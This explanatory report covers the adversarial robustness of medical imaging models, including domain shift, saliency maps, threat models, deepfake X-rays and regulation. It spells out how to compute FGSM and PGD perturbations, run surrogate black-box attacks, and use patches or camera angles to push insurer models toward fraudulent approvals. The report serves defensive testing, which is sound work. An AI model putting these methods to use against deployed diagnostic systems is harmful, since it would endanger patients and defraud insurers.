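# Adversarial robustness of medical imaging models under domain shift, and what explanations can show

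## How medical imaging models read images and how small changes mislead them

A medical imaging model is a program that takes in an X-ray, a scan or a photograph of tissue and returns a score for one or more diseases. Almost all current models are neural networks, which calculate the score through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The constants in those steps are called parameters, and a computer tunes them on many example images. Hospitals can already buy many of these models. In *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and Youn (2026) counted 1,430 authorisations of AI-enabled devices by the US Food and Drug Administration up to the end of 2025, and radiology made up 77.5% of those from the last three years. They point out that authorisation does not mean adoption, so the count is a poor guide to daily use.

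Researchers have found three weaknesses in medical imaging models. A change to the image too slight for a doctor to notice can reverse the model's diagnosis. Accuracy can fall when the images come from another hospital or scanner. The coloured overlays that developers offer as explanations can highlight the wrong thing. It is unclear whether these weaknesses are closely related.

### One X-ray, from the scanner to a decision

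When a patient has a chest X-ray, the machine saves the image in DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), a standard from the 1980s that, as *Transforming Medical Imaging* explains, lets devices from different makers exchange images. The file, which has a header with details about the examination, goes to the hospital's image archive, usually called PACS (picture archiving and communication system), and a copy goes from there to the server that runs the model. In the system for CT scans that *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes, the server identifies which algorithms apply to the study, then returns an overlay for the radiologist to check and a structured result for the report. Things can go wrong before the model runs. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement from five radiology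 societies, warns that headers may be incomplete and that study names vary a lot, so the header alone is often not enough to get the right images to the right model.

CheXNet, a 121-layer network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017, *CheXNet*), is an old model, but its steps are easy to follow. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), who assembled the images for *ChestX-ray8*, report that a chest X-ray usually measures about 2,000 by 3,000 pixels. They reduced each one to 1,024 by 1,024 and set the grey levels by the default display settings in the DICOM header. CheXNet's developers reduced the images again to 224 by 224, leaving about 50,000 pixels, less than 1% of the original six million. The software then rescales the brightness to match the average of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and the network uses the result to compute a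 probability of pneumonia between 0 and 1.

To turn the score into a decision, someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a warning and decide what happens after a warning. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* mentions one use, moving urgent examinations up the radiologist's worklist. If the threshold is 0.5, a change to the image that lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.4 sends the patient back to the ordinary queue.

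### What the model learned from

CheXNet learned from ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 frontal X-rays of 30,805 patients. Its developers divided the images into a training set of 98,637 for tuning the parameters, a validation set of 6,351 for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set of 420 for measuring the final version's performance. No patient appears in more than one set, because the model could otherwise do well on the test by matching a ribcage to one in the training set.

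Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong a score is. CheXNet's loss is essentially the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If the patient does have pneumonia, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The developers also gave the rare positive cases more weight. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, showing how fast the loss rises or falls as that parameter changes. Training computes the gradient on a few images, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

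The same calculation works on the pixels. With the parameters held fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss. An attacker then changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Most later additions to this idea concern how the attacker takes these steps.

Model performance is usually reported as accuracy or AUC. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and it can make a poor model look good when a disease is rare. Wang and colleagues labelled 1,062 of their 108,948 images as pneumonia, so a program that always answers "no pneumonia" would be right on 99% of them. The AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) avoids this problem. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives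 an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. CheXNet reached 0.768 for pneumonia and 0.937 for emphysema. Some attack experiments produce values near 0, which means that the model ranks nearly every healthy patient above nearly every sick one.

### Three kinds of change

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model give a wrong output. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, trained a model to tell X-rays with a collapsed lung from X-rays with no finding. The model classified 94.9% of unaltered images correctly (its clean accuracy) and 0% of attacked images correctly (its robust accuracy). Its average confidence in the wrong answers was 100%, although the researchers could see no change in the images.

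This was a white-box attack, meaning the attackers could see the model's parameters and gradients. In a black-box attack they cannot, so Finlayson and colleagues trained a second model of the same design, called a surrogate, computed the perturbations on it, and gave the altered images to the first model. The first model classified 15.1% of them correctly. The degree to which perturbations computed on one model also mislead another is called their transferability. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong answer, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer, but the two are equivalent when there are only two possible answers.

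A corruption is a degradation that isn't designed to mislead the model, such as noise, blur or weak contrast. In *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) compared corruptions with adversarial perturbations on models that outline structures in brain MRI scans. They scored the models by the Dice overlap with an expert's outline, where 1 is a perfect match. They used Rician noise as the corruption and set its level so that the noisy images were as similar to the originals as the adversarial images were, by a standard measure of visual similarity.

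| Model | Unaltered scans | Noise | Adversarial perturbations (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegNet | 0.842 | 0.595 | 0.470 |
| U-Net | 0.862 | 0.759 | 0.453 |
| DenseNet | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.667 |

The computed change reduced all three models' performance more than noise did. But noise still hurt SegNet's performance a lot and DenseNet's hardly at all, although the two perform almost equally well on unaltered scans. The dataset had only 27 scans, a fifth of them used for testing, so the exact values are not very reliable.

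The third kind of change is domain shift, in which the images come from a different source but nobody has altered them. For example, a model trained on ChestX-ray14 might be given an X-ray from the Hospital San Juan in Spain, the source of the *PadChest* dataset (Bustos, 2019). The scanner, protocol and patients may differ, and PadChest has six position views where ChestX-ray14 has only frontal ones. Domain shift can't be measured by comparing an altered image with its original, as a perturbation or corruption can, because there is no original. If accuracy falls at the new hospital, the cause may be the scanner, the mix of patients, or differences in how people there label images.

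Corruptions and attacks are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, searched for the weakest blur that would change a model's answer on each X-ray. These blurs reduced accuracy from about 70% to between 3% and 6%. In their discussion, they describe attacks of this type as almost unsuccessful, which does not fit their results table. Most of the blurred images were easy to spot by eye, though, unlike those from gradient attacks.

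### How small is small

The perturbation budget, which most papers write as epsilon, is the largest change that a test allows. An ordinary greyscale image has 256 levels, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1. On that scale a budget of 1/255 is one grey level, a change that hardly anyone could see on a screen. A pixel with the value 120 can only stay the same or become 119 or 121.

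An attack's budget, the most it may change each pixel, can only be interpreted if the pixel scale is known. Finlayson and colleagues allowed a change of 0.02 per pixel but did not state the scale. This is about five grey levels if their pixels ran from 0 to 1, or two and a half if they ran from −1 to 1. After the kind of rescaling that CheXNet uses, it would be little more than one. A model might withstand the attack on one of these scales and fail on another.

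Other tests limit the change over the whole image, usually as a distance. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every pixel. If all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image change by 1/255, the distance is 224/255, or 0.88. An attacker could reach the same distance by changing a single pixel from black almost to white. Single-pixel attacks seem to work poorly on X-rays. The one that Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tried failed on every image in their test set.

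Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that small changes to an image can mislead neural networks mainly because the networks are close to linear. A toy model illustrates this. It multiplies each of an image's 50,176 pixel values by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05, adds the results, and converts the sum to a probability with a logistic function. If every pixel moves by one grey level (1/255) in the direction that raises the sum, each contributes only 0.0002, but together they add 9.8, enough to raise a probability of 1% to above 99%. If each pixel moves by the same amount in a random direction, the contributions mostly cancel. The sum then typically changes by about 0.04, and the probability stays at about 1%. Real networks are not linear, but the argument only requires them to be roughly linear over very small changes to the image.

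Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had discovered the effect a year earlier and named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly when random noise made them hardly readable, but computed changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of these altered digits also fooled networks trained on a separate half of the data. Studies of medical images followed in April 2018, from Paschali and colleagues, who believed theirs was the first, and from Finlayson and colleagues. *A Comprehensive Review and Analysis of Deep Learning-Based Medical Image Adversarial Attack* also lists a conference paper on retinal images by Shah and colleagues from that month. A year later, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) reported in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis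 Systems* that medical models can be easier to fool than models for everyday photographs, but that simple detectors could identify the attacked images with an AUC above 0.98. A detector also has to withstand adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Research on attacks continues, with *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* appearing in August 2026.

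### Large datasets that are narrow

Public collections of chest X-rays are large, but nearly all their variety comes from differences between patients. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes 377,110 images, all from one medical centre in Boston. PadChest has more than 160,000 from one Spanish hospital, and the ChestX-ray images come from the archive of one American institute. A single hospital has a limited number of scanners and its own way of positioning patients and setting exposure, which makes it hard to separate signs of disease from the effects of the hospital's equipment and practices.

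Positive cases are also scarce. In *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) attribute this to privacy, rare conditions and the cost of collecting data, and they expect the scarcity to make overfitting and manipulation worse. In ChestX-ray8, about 1% of the images are labelled pneumonia and 77% are labelled normal.

Software labeled the 100,000 X-rays from the radiologists' reports, without anyone looking at the images again. It searched the reports for the names of diseases and was designed to discard negated ones ("clear of pneumothorax"). Wang and colleagues checked their software on another collection, whose reports people had annotated by hand. Of the reports it marked as pneumonia, 66% had that annotation, and it found 40% of the reports that mentioned a mass. These rates are rough because the check included only 40 reports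 with pneumonia and 15 with a mass. A model trained on such labels learns some of the software's mistakes.

Medical imaging models often share training data or starting weights. CheXNet, the collapsed-lung model of Finlayson and colleagues, and both networks of Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues all learned from ChestX-ray14, and many models start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Finlayson and colleagues suspected that this similarity makes it easier to build perturbations that transfer between models. That may well be true for black-box attacks, but it cannot fully explain why the models are fragile. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, and white-box gradient attacks still reduced accuracy to 0% or 1%.

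### Explanations, remedies and the open question

A saliency map is an overlay marking the pixels or regions said to have influenced a model's output. CheXNet produces these maps, and in the published examples they highlight the diseased area. However, a few chosen examples are weak evidence about the maps for other images.

Domain adaptation means adjusting a model to a new hospital using images from that hospital, which are often unlabelled. Domain generalisation is harder because developers try to prepare a model for hospitals from which they have no images.

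Adversarial training teaches a model to correctly classify images perturbed to fool it by training it on those images with their correct labels. Dong and colleagues call it the defence that has received the most attention. Finlayson and colleagues had already warned that this kind of robustness can reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

Vulnerability to attack, poor results at new hospitals and misleading saliency maps may share a cause. A model can learn any pattern that lowers its training loss. Some of these patterns are shortcuts, cues that predict the label in the training data but aren't signs of the disease. A chest tube is a plausible shortcut for collapsed lung, since it shows that the patient has already been treated for one. Others are nonrobust features, which help predict the label but can be reversed by a tiny perturbation. A narrow dataset might contain many patterns of both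 kinds, and a model that relies on them could show all three weaknesses.

Early evidence does not settle whether the three weaknesses have one cause, or which tests expose them. DenseNet withstood noise, but its performance still dropped considerably under perturbations. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) reports an experiment on CAMELYON17, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals. The experiment measured certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change within a given size limit alters the model's answer. Only part of that guarantee held at a hospital that had supplied no training images. A good result under attack offers some reassurance about the next hospital only if the weaknesses share a cause. Otherwise, each weakness needs its own test.

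## Deciding which changes to test against

Nobody can test a model on every possible change to an image, so testers have to decide which changes matter where the model will be used. Security engineers start with a threat model, a short description of who might attack a system and how. For an imaging model, it should cover the attacker's goal, what they can alter and when, and what they know about the model. Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025), in *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology*, classify attacks on radiology models in much the same way. Many changes, such as a new scanner, don't involve an attacker, and a test plan has to include those too.

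### What to write down

Even when a model has only two possible answers, an attacker may benefit from only one kind of error. A doctor who hopes to bill for unnecessary operations, for example, needs the model to label healthy patients as ill. Overall robust accuracy can hide the error that matters. Suppose a test set has 900 healthy patients and 100 with cancer, and an attack reverses the result for every cancer patient but no healthy one. Robust accuracy could still be 90%, although the model now misses every cancer. Testers should therefore report results for sick and healthy patients separately.

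An attacker's access depends partly on when they attack. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* distinguishes data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the training data, from evasion, where they alter the images given to a trained model. Evasion usually means editing the image file, but an attacker could also change what the camera sees.

Finlayson and colleagues tested visible patches, computed to mislead a model wherever they appear in an image, on three models, one each for eye photographs, chest X-rays and skin photographs. Patches computed on the model under attack reduced accuracy to below 1% in all three cases. Patches made from ordinary images of the class the attacker wanted left accuracy between 67.5% and 92.1%. The researchers suggest that an eye doctor could stick a computed patch on the camera lens so that every patient tests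 positive. But they added their patches with software, so the experiment doesn't show that a patch would work on a real lens.

The perturbation budget should also depend on who will look at the image afterwards. If a radiologist will see it, the change has to be too small to notice. If only software will process it, an attacker can use a visible patch, so a test that allows each pixel to change by only one grey level would make the model look safer than it is.

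Attackers' knowledge can range from the model's full parameters to a single yes or no for each image they submit. A white-box test, which assumes full knowledge of the model, shows the worst case, but an outsider would more likely have to develop the attack on a surrogate model. The number of attempts also matters, because someone who can submit thousands of images without consequences can learn much more than someone who gets three tries.

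### An insurer's check on photographs of moles

Dermatologists in the United States generally earn a fee for each procedure. Finlayson and colleagues mention one in Florida who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. They imagine an insurer that tries to prevent such operations by running a melanoma model on a photograph of each mole before paying for its removal.

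In this example, the attacker is a dishonest dermatologist who wants a benign mole labelled malignant. They control the camera and the file. They can't see the model's parameters, but they learn whether the insurer approved each claim, and they could train a surrogate on public skin photographs, which is where Finlayson and colleagues got their training images. They can't experiment freely, because every attempt is a claim in their own name. The insurer might also have a person review some photographs or check that they show the right patient, so the change must be hard to see and must not alter the patient's identifying features.

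This description determines most of the test. The tester collects photographs of moles that experts agree are benign, perturbs them towards "malignant" using a surrogate, and reports how many cross the insurer's threshold. A white-box run gives the worst case. The two results can differ widely. In the 2018 experiments, the skin model correctly classified 87.6% of unaltered images, 37.9% of images perturbed using a surrogate, and none of those perturbed using the model itself. The surrogate had the same design as the model under attack, so a real outsider might succeed less often.

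Borderline moles need a separate test set. Specialists often disagree about them, so a reviewer would struggle to prove the model wrong, and an attacker would benefit from altering those photographs first. The tester should also try changes that require no computation on pixels. Researchers have fooled image models by rotating a picture to a carefully chosen angle. A dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle, so this manipulation is very hard to call fraud.

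### A hospital triage tool

With a tool that moves urgent chest X-rays up the radiologist's worklist, the staff who take the images gain nothing from a wrong answer. A more plausible attacker is an intruder on the hospital network who wants to cause disruption or harm a particular patient. To lower an urgent X-ray's score, the intruder would have to alter the file between the scanner and the server that runs the model. If that server is in the hospital, the intruder might be able to copy the model, which would make a white-box attack realistic.

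A radiologist still reads every X-ray eventually, so the immediate harm is delay. The useful measurements are the share of urgent X-rays that the attack pushes below the threshold and the extra time those patients wait. The perturbation also has to be small enough for the radiologist to miss.

This attack is possible but a strange choice for someone with that much access, who could simply delete the warning or lock the whole image archive and demand money. The tool will certainly encounter new scanners, portable machines and poorly exposed images, so I expect a sensible test plan to start with these and leave the white-box attack until later.

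### The financial motive

The argument that someone would attack an imaging model is mostly about money. Finlayson and colleagues noted in a 2018 preprint that the United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and cited an estimate that fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) presented the argument to a policy audience in *Science*.

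American doctors and hospitals use billing codes to describe each visit to the insurer, and these codes determine the payment. Insurers screen the claims with software, increasingly using machine learning. Some providers respond by "upcoding", or billing for a more expensive service than the one they delivered. Others stay within the rules but choose among accurate codes to get past the software. The *Science* article describes advice on the website of the Endocrine Society, a medical association, not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers are likely to reject that combination. The society suggested billing for the specific conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues take this as a sign that the incentives for more sophisticated attacks may already exist.

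They expect fraud to escalate as insurers ask for more evidence. If an insurer wants a photograph of the mole, a dishonest doctor might first send one of someone else's mole. If the insurer then checks that photographs belong to the right patient, the doctor would have to alter the patient's real photograph.

Insurers and drug companies have motives too, as well as doctors. An insurer could perturb eye photographs that show mild disease so that fewer patients qualify for surgery it has to pay for. A drug company could perturb scans taken after treatment, if a regulator let a model measure the tumours. The 2018 preprint cites a median revenue of $1.67 billion per cancer drug four years after approval, so a company could be strongly tempted.

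Finlayson and colleagues also argue that medicine is an unusually easy target. Hospitals take images with standard positions and exposure, so a perturbation doesn't have to survive changing light and viewpoints, as it would on a road sign. Hospital software changes slowly, so a known weakness in a model might last for years. In 2013, most American hospitals were still using diagnosis codes from 1978.

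I find the argument about incentives persuasive, but its link to imaging models is still conditional, because the cases of the insurer, the drug trial and the eye surgery are all hypothetical. In 2019 many insurers were beginning to ask for images and text as evidence, but that falls short of letting a model decide the payment. The motive is probably also weaker where doctors earn a salary, although the 2019 article claims that its lessons apply beyond the American system.

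### Whether attacks are realistic

Someone who can alter an image file can often do something simpler, such as rewriting the report or inserting a fake image. Finlayson and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, pointing out that X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones and with images from previous claims. That check would catch a photograph of someone else's mole but not a perturbed photograph of the patient's own.

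This is a good answer for the insurer's check. The insurer runs the model and records the decision, so the image may be the only thing the doctor can change. The answer is much weaker for the hospital, where an intruder who can reach the images can probably reach the reports too. It also depends on the insurer checking identity, because otherwise swapping photographs remains easier. Image generators may have weakened the answer since 2018, as a forger might now be able to add a disease to the patient's own image.

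There is no well-known case of anyone attacking a clinically deployed imaging model with an adversarial perturbation. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that such attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context". Attacks may have gone unnoticed, because a perturbed image looks normal and a hospital would have little reason to investigate it. Still, a threat that nobody has observed shouldn't take up most of a testing budget without a specific reason.

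The attacks that hospitals do report are quite different. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), European healthcare providers had at least 289 cybersecurity incidents in 2024, and ransomware accounted for an estimated 71% of those that disrupted patient care. The FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in American health care in 2025. AuntMinnie's *Cybersecurity* lists a data breach at a radiology practice in the Pacific Northwest that affected 348,118 people. But Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), told Healthcare in Europe that there is no published data on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments.

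Differences between scanners and patients affect models during normal use, without any attacker. I think most hospitals should therefore test against domain shift and corruptions first. The order should change when the person who supplies the image benefits from the model's answer, as in the insurer's check.

### Images with false content

An adversarial perturbation misleads the model, but a radiologist looking at the same X-ray would still give the correct diagnosis. A forger can instead change the visible content, for example by adding a fracture or generating an X-ray of a patient who doesn't exist. A model that reports the added fracture has classified the image correctly, but the image is false. Making the model more resistant to small perturbations wouldn't help with that. The hospital needs some way to tell where the image came from, such as a digital signature added at capture.

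People are not very good at spotting such images. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a study published in *Radiology* on 24 March 2026. Seventeen radiologists from 12 centres in six countries took part. The study used two sets of X-rays, 264 images in total, half real and half generated. One set mixed real X-rays of various body parts with images from ChatGPT. The other contained real chest X-rays and fakes from RoentGen, an open-source generator developed by Stanford researchers.

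The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the ChatGPT images without knowing the purpose of the study. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% mentioned generated images, which would be seven of the 17. Once they knew some images were fake, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy on average, where guessing would give about 50%. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92% on the ChatGPT set and from 62% to 78% on the RoentGen set. More years of experience didn't help, but specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists.

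The researchers gave the same task to four general-purpose AI models, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Their accuracy ranged from 57% to 85% on the ChatGPT images and from 52% to 89% on the RoentGen ones. GPT-4o missed some of the fakes in the ChatGPT set, even though it had made them. Newer models have replaced these four, so the scores may be out of date. The lead author, Mickael Tordjman, said the fakes shared some signs. Their bones were too smooth, their lungs were too symmetrical, and the fractures often affected only one side of the bone.

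An accuracy of 75% would be less useful in a hospital than it sounds, because fakes would be rare. Suppose one X-ray in 1,000 is fake, and a radiologist correctly identifies 75% of both fake and real images. Out of 100,000 X-rays, they would correctly flag 75 fakes and wrongly flag 24,975 real images, so only about one flagged image in 334 would be fake. The study also doesn't show how a diagnostic model would handle these images, since it only tested whether they could be recognised as real or fake. Its results are a reason to check where images come from, but they don't measure how well a model resists perturbations.

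### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

The EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples by name in *Article 15* (European Commission, online copy), which covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers of these systems have to declare their accuracy in the instructions and make them as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in their surroundings. They also have to protect the systems from "unauthorised third parties" who try to change their outputs, with measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate".

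Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks, but the article sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy. For now, developers have to justify their own choice of tests. Attack tests alone are unlikely to be enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, distinguishes adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which it associates with domain shift.

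The wording fits the hospital better than the insurer. An intruder on a hospital network is clearly an unauthorised third party, but a dermatologist who submits photographs through the normal channel has permission, so the phrase may not cover them. The insurer's model also might not count as a medical device.

Most AI imaging products count as high-risk because EU device law already requires an outside body to assess them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the Article 15 duties for these products by a year, to 2 August 2028. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Products already on the market by August 2028 are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

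In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to them directly. The European Parliament's health committee has since supported removing duplicate requirements for AI devices, as Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports, but that position is not law.

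The US Food and Drug Administration covers device cybersecurity and AI-enabled devices in separate guidance documents. It issued the one on AI-enabled devices as a draft in January 2025. Applicants should check the current version and status of both.

American radiologists also have professional guidance on security in *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats*, a joint white paper that Chen, Desjardins and colleagues (2025) wrote for the American College of Radiology (ACR) and SIIM. People sometimes call it the new guidelines because it was presented at SIIM's 2026 meeting, but it dates from 2025. AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity* reports that it is meant to replace a 2019 document on the privacy and security of electronic medical information. Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in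 Medicine cybersecurity* lists layered safeguards, staff training and regular practice at responding to incidents among the paper's main recommendations. These measures make it harder for an intruder to reach the images, but they don't show how a hospital's model would respond to an altered one.

The two organisations produced a practice parameter for imaging AI in 2026. The ICE Community reports that the ACR's council approved it at the college's annual meeting. It sets out steps for imaging facilities that use AI. The ACR also runs a registry, Assess-AI, that helps facilities monitor how their models perform. This monitoring is most relevant to domain shift, since the records could reveal a drop in performance after a scanner change.

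### Matching the tests to the setting

The same reasoning applies to other settings, such as screening without a clinician. In April 2018, the Food and Drug Administration announced its first approval of an image-based diagnostic tool that works without a doctor's input.

| Setting | Main concern | Tests to run first | Tests to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer checks images that doctors submit | The doctor gains from approval | Small perturbations towards approval, computed on a surrogate; changes of camera angle | White-box attack; swapped and generated images |
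| Hospital triage, with a radiologist reading every image | New scanners, portable machines and poor-quality images | Images from every scanner in use; realistic noise, blur and contrast changes | White-box attack that lowers the scores of urgent cases |
| Screening without a clinician | Nobody sees the image before the result goes out | Images from every site and camera type; realistic corruptions | White-box attack, including visible patches |
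| Drug trial in which a model measures tumours | The company gains from a good result | Perturbations of scans taken after treatment, aimed at smaller measurements | Scanner changes between the first scan and later ones |
| Images as evidence in a legal claim | Someone gains from a false injury | Checks on the image's origin; generated and edited images | Small perturbations, if a model helps to decide the claim |

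## Running a worst-case attack on the model

In a worst-case test, the tester runs a white-box attack with unlimited attempts. For each test image, they look for the most damaging change within the perturbation budget. Most published tests of medical models use FGSM, a one-step method, or PGD, a many-step method, to search for this change. The AutoAttack package combines several methods for the same search.

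### What the attacker tries to maximise

Dong and colleagues write the attacker's task as follows:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, f is the model and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. The perturbation δ (delta) has one number per pixel, and the budget ε (epsilon) is the most any pixel can change. This is a limit on the L-infinity norm of δ. The attacker looks for the δ within this limit that maximises the loss for the correct label. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead chooses a wrong label and minimises the loss for that label.

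For a large network, this problem can't be solved exactly in practice, because the loss varies in complicated ways and there are too many possible perturbations to try them all. An attack therefore runs a limited search for a perturbation that gives a high loss. If it finds one that changes the answer, the model has failed on that image, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on the altered image. If it finds none, a harmful perturbation may still exist. The reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a better attack might lower it.

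### FGSM, a single step

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014. It changes the image once:

altered image = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

The tester runs the image through the model, then computes the loss and its gradient for each pixel. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient. It brightens a pixel by the full budget if brightening would raise the loss, and darkens it by the full budget if brightening would lower the loss. The software then clips any values outside the valid range, since a black background pixel can't get darker.

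FGSM moves a pixel with almost no influence as far as the most important one because the budget limits each pixel separately, so moving a minor pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move. If the loss were linear within the budget, FGSM would find the best possible attack with one gradient calculation.

This is easy to check with the linear toy model from earlier, which has 50,176 pixels scaled from 0 to 1, if we set every weight to +0.01 or −0.01. With a budget of 1/255, each pixel can move the sum by up to 0.01/255, or about 0.00004. FGSM changes every pixel in the direction that raises the sum, so the total increase is 50,176 × 0.01/255, or about 1.97. If the model originally gave the patient an 18% probability of disease, the sum rises from −1.52 to 0.45. The probability becomes about 61%, which is above a threshold of 50%.

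Suppose the tester instead moves every pixel up or down by 1/255 at random. The standard deviation of the change in the sum is 0.01/255 multiplied by the square root of 50,176, or about 0.009. That would typically move the probability from 18% by about a tenth of a percentage point. The attack changes the sum by 224 times this standard deviation, although it also moves every pixel by 1/255.

The smallest budget that would work for this patient is 0.77 of a grey level, which moves the sum from −1.52 to 0. A tester can report this minimum for every image instead of choosing one budget and counting failures, although for a real network the attack only estimates the minimum.

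Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM on a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, the straight-line assumption is only rough. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the networks it examined were less linear in the direction FGSM chooses than in random directions, and presents this as evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples. Whatever the explanation, a single large step can miss a curve in the loss that several small steps would follow.

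### PGD, many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the FGSM step repeatedly, each time by a small amount α (alpha), and recalculates the gradient in between. A typical run goes like this:

1. Start at a random point within the budget, by adding a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
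3. If a pixel has gone beyond the budget, move it back to the edge. This is the "projection" in the name.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Start again from another random point, and count the image as a failure if any run changed the answer.

With a budget of one grey level, a pixel with the value 120 on the scale from 0 to 255 can range from 119 to 121. If PGD starts the pixel at 120.4 and moves it by a tenth of a level per step, it reaches 121 after six steps, as long as brightening it keeps raising the loss. The projection then holds it there. But the other pixels are changing too, and after ten steps, darkening this pixel may raise the loss more. PGD can then reverse the pixel's direction, whereas FGSM can't because it takes only one step.

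The steps should add up to at least 2ε, the full width of a pixel's allowed range, because a pixel may need to cross all of it. Ma and colleagues used 20 steps of ε/10, which is just enough. They also tested the basic iterative method (BIM), which is like PGD but starts from the original image. Its 40 steps of ε/40 add up to ε, so a pixel reaches the edge of its range only if its gradient never changes sign.

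### What AutoAttack adds

PGD leaves several choices to the tester, and a tester who wants a model to look robust can choose settings that weaken the attack, perhaps without realising it. Croce and Hein tried to remove these choices with AutoAttack, presented in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks and counts the model as correct on an image only if the model withstands all of them.

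Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a loss based on the gaps between the model's scores, which helps when the model is so confident that the gradient of the ordinary loss is close to zero. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, so it can still succeed when they are misleading. It changes square blocks of the image at random and keeps the changes that make the answer worse.

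Croce and Hein's tables show that a weak attack can overstate a model's robustness. One model had a published robust accuracy of 35.1% on photographs, which AutoAttack reduced to 28.3%. Another model's fell only from 73.3% to 72.9%, so the original test of that model had been nearly as strong as AutoAttack.

AutoAttack can also change which model looks more robust, so choosing a model on PGD results alone can mean choosing the weaker one. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) tested 20 networks for everyday photographs with both 40-step PGD and AutoAttack. With a budget of 0.001, Swin-S had 40.0% robust accuracy under PGD and SEResNet50 had 35.4%. Under AutoAttack, Swin-S fell to 7.9% and SEResNet50 to 21.6%.

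AutoAttack's second attack doesn't work on a medical model with only two classes, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", because its loss divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. The tester has to replace that attack, for example with PGD on the plain difference between the two scores.

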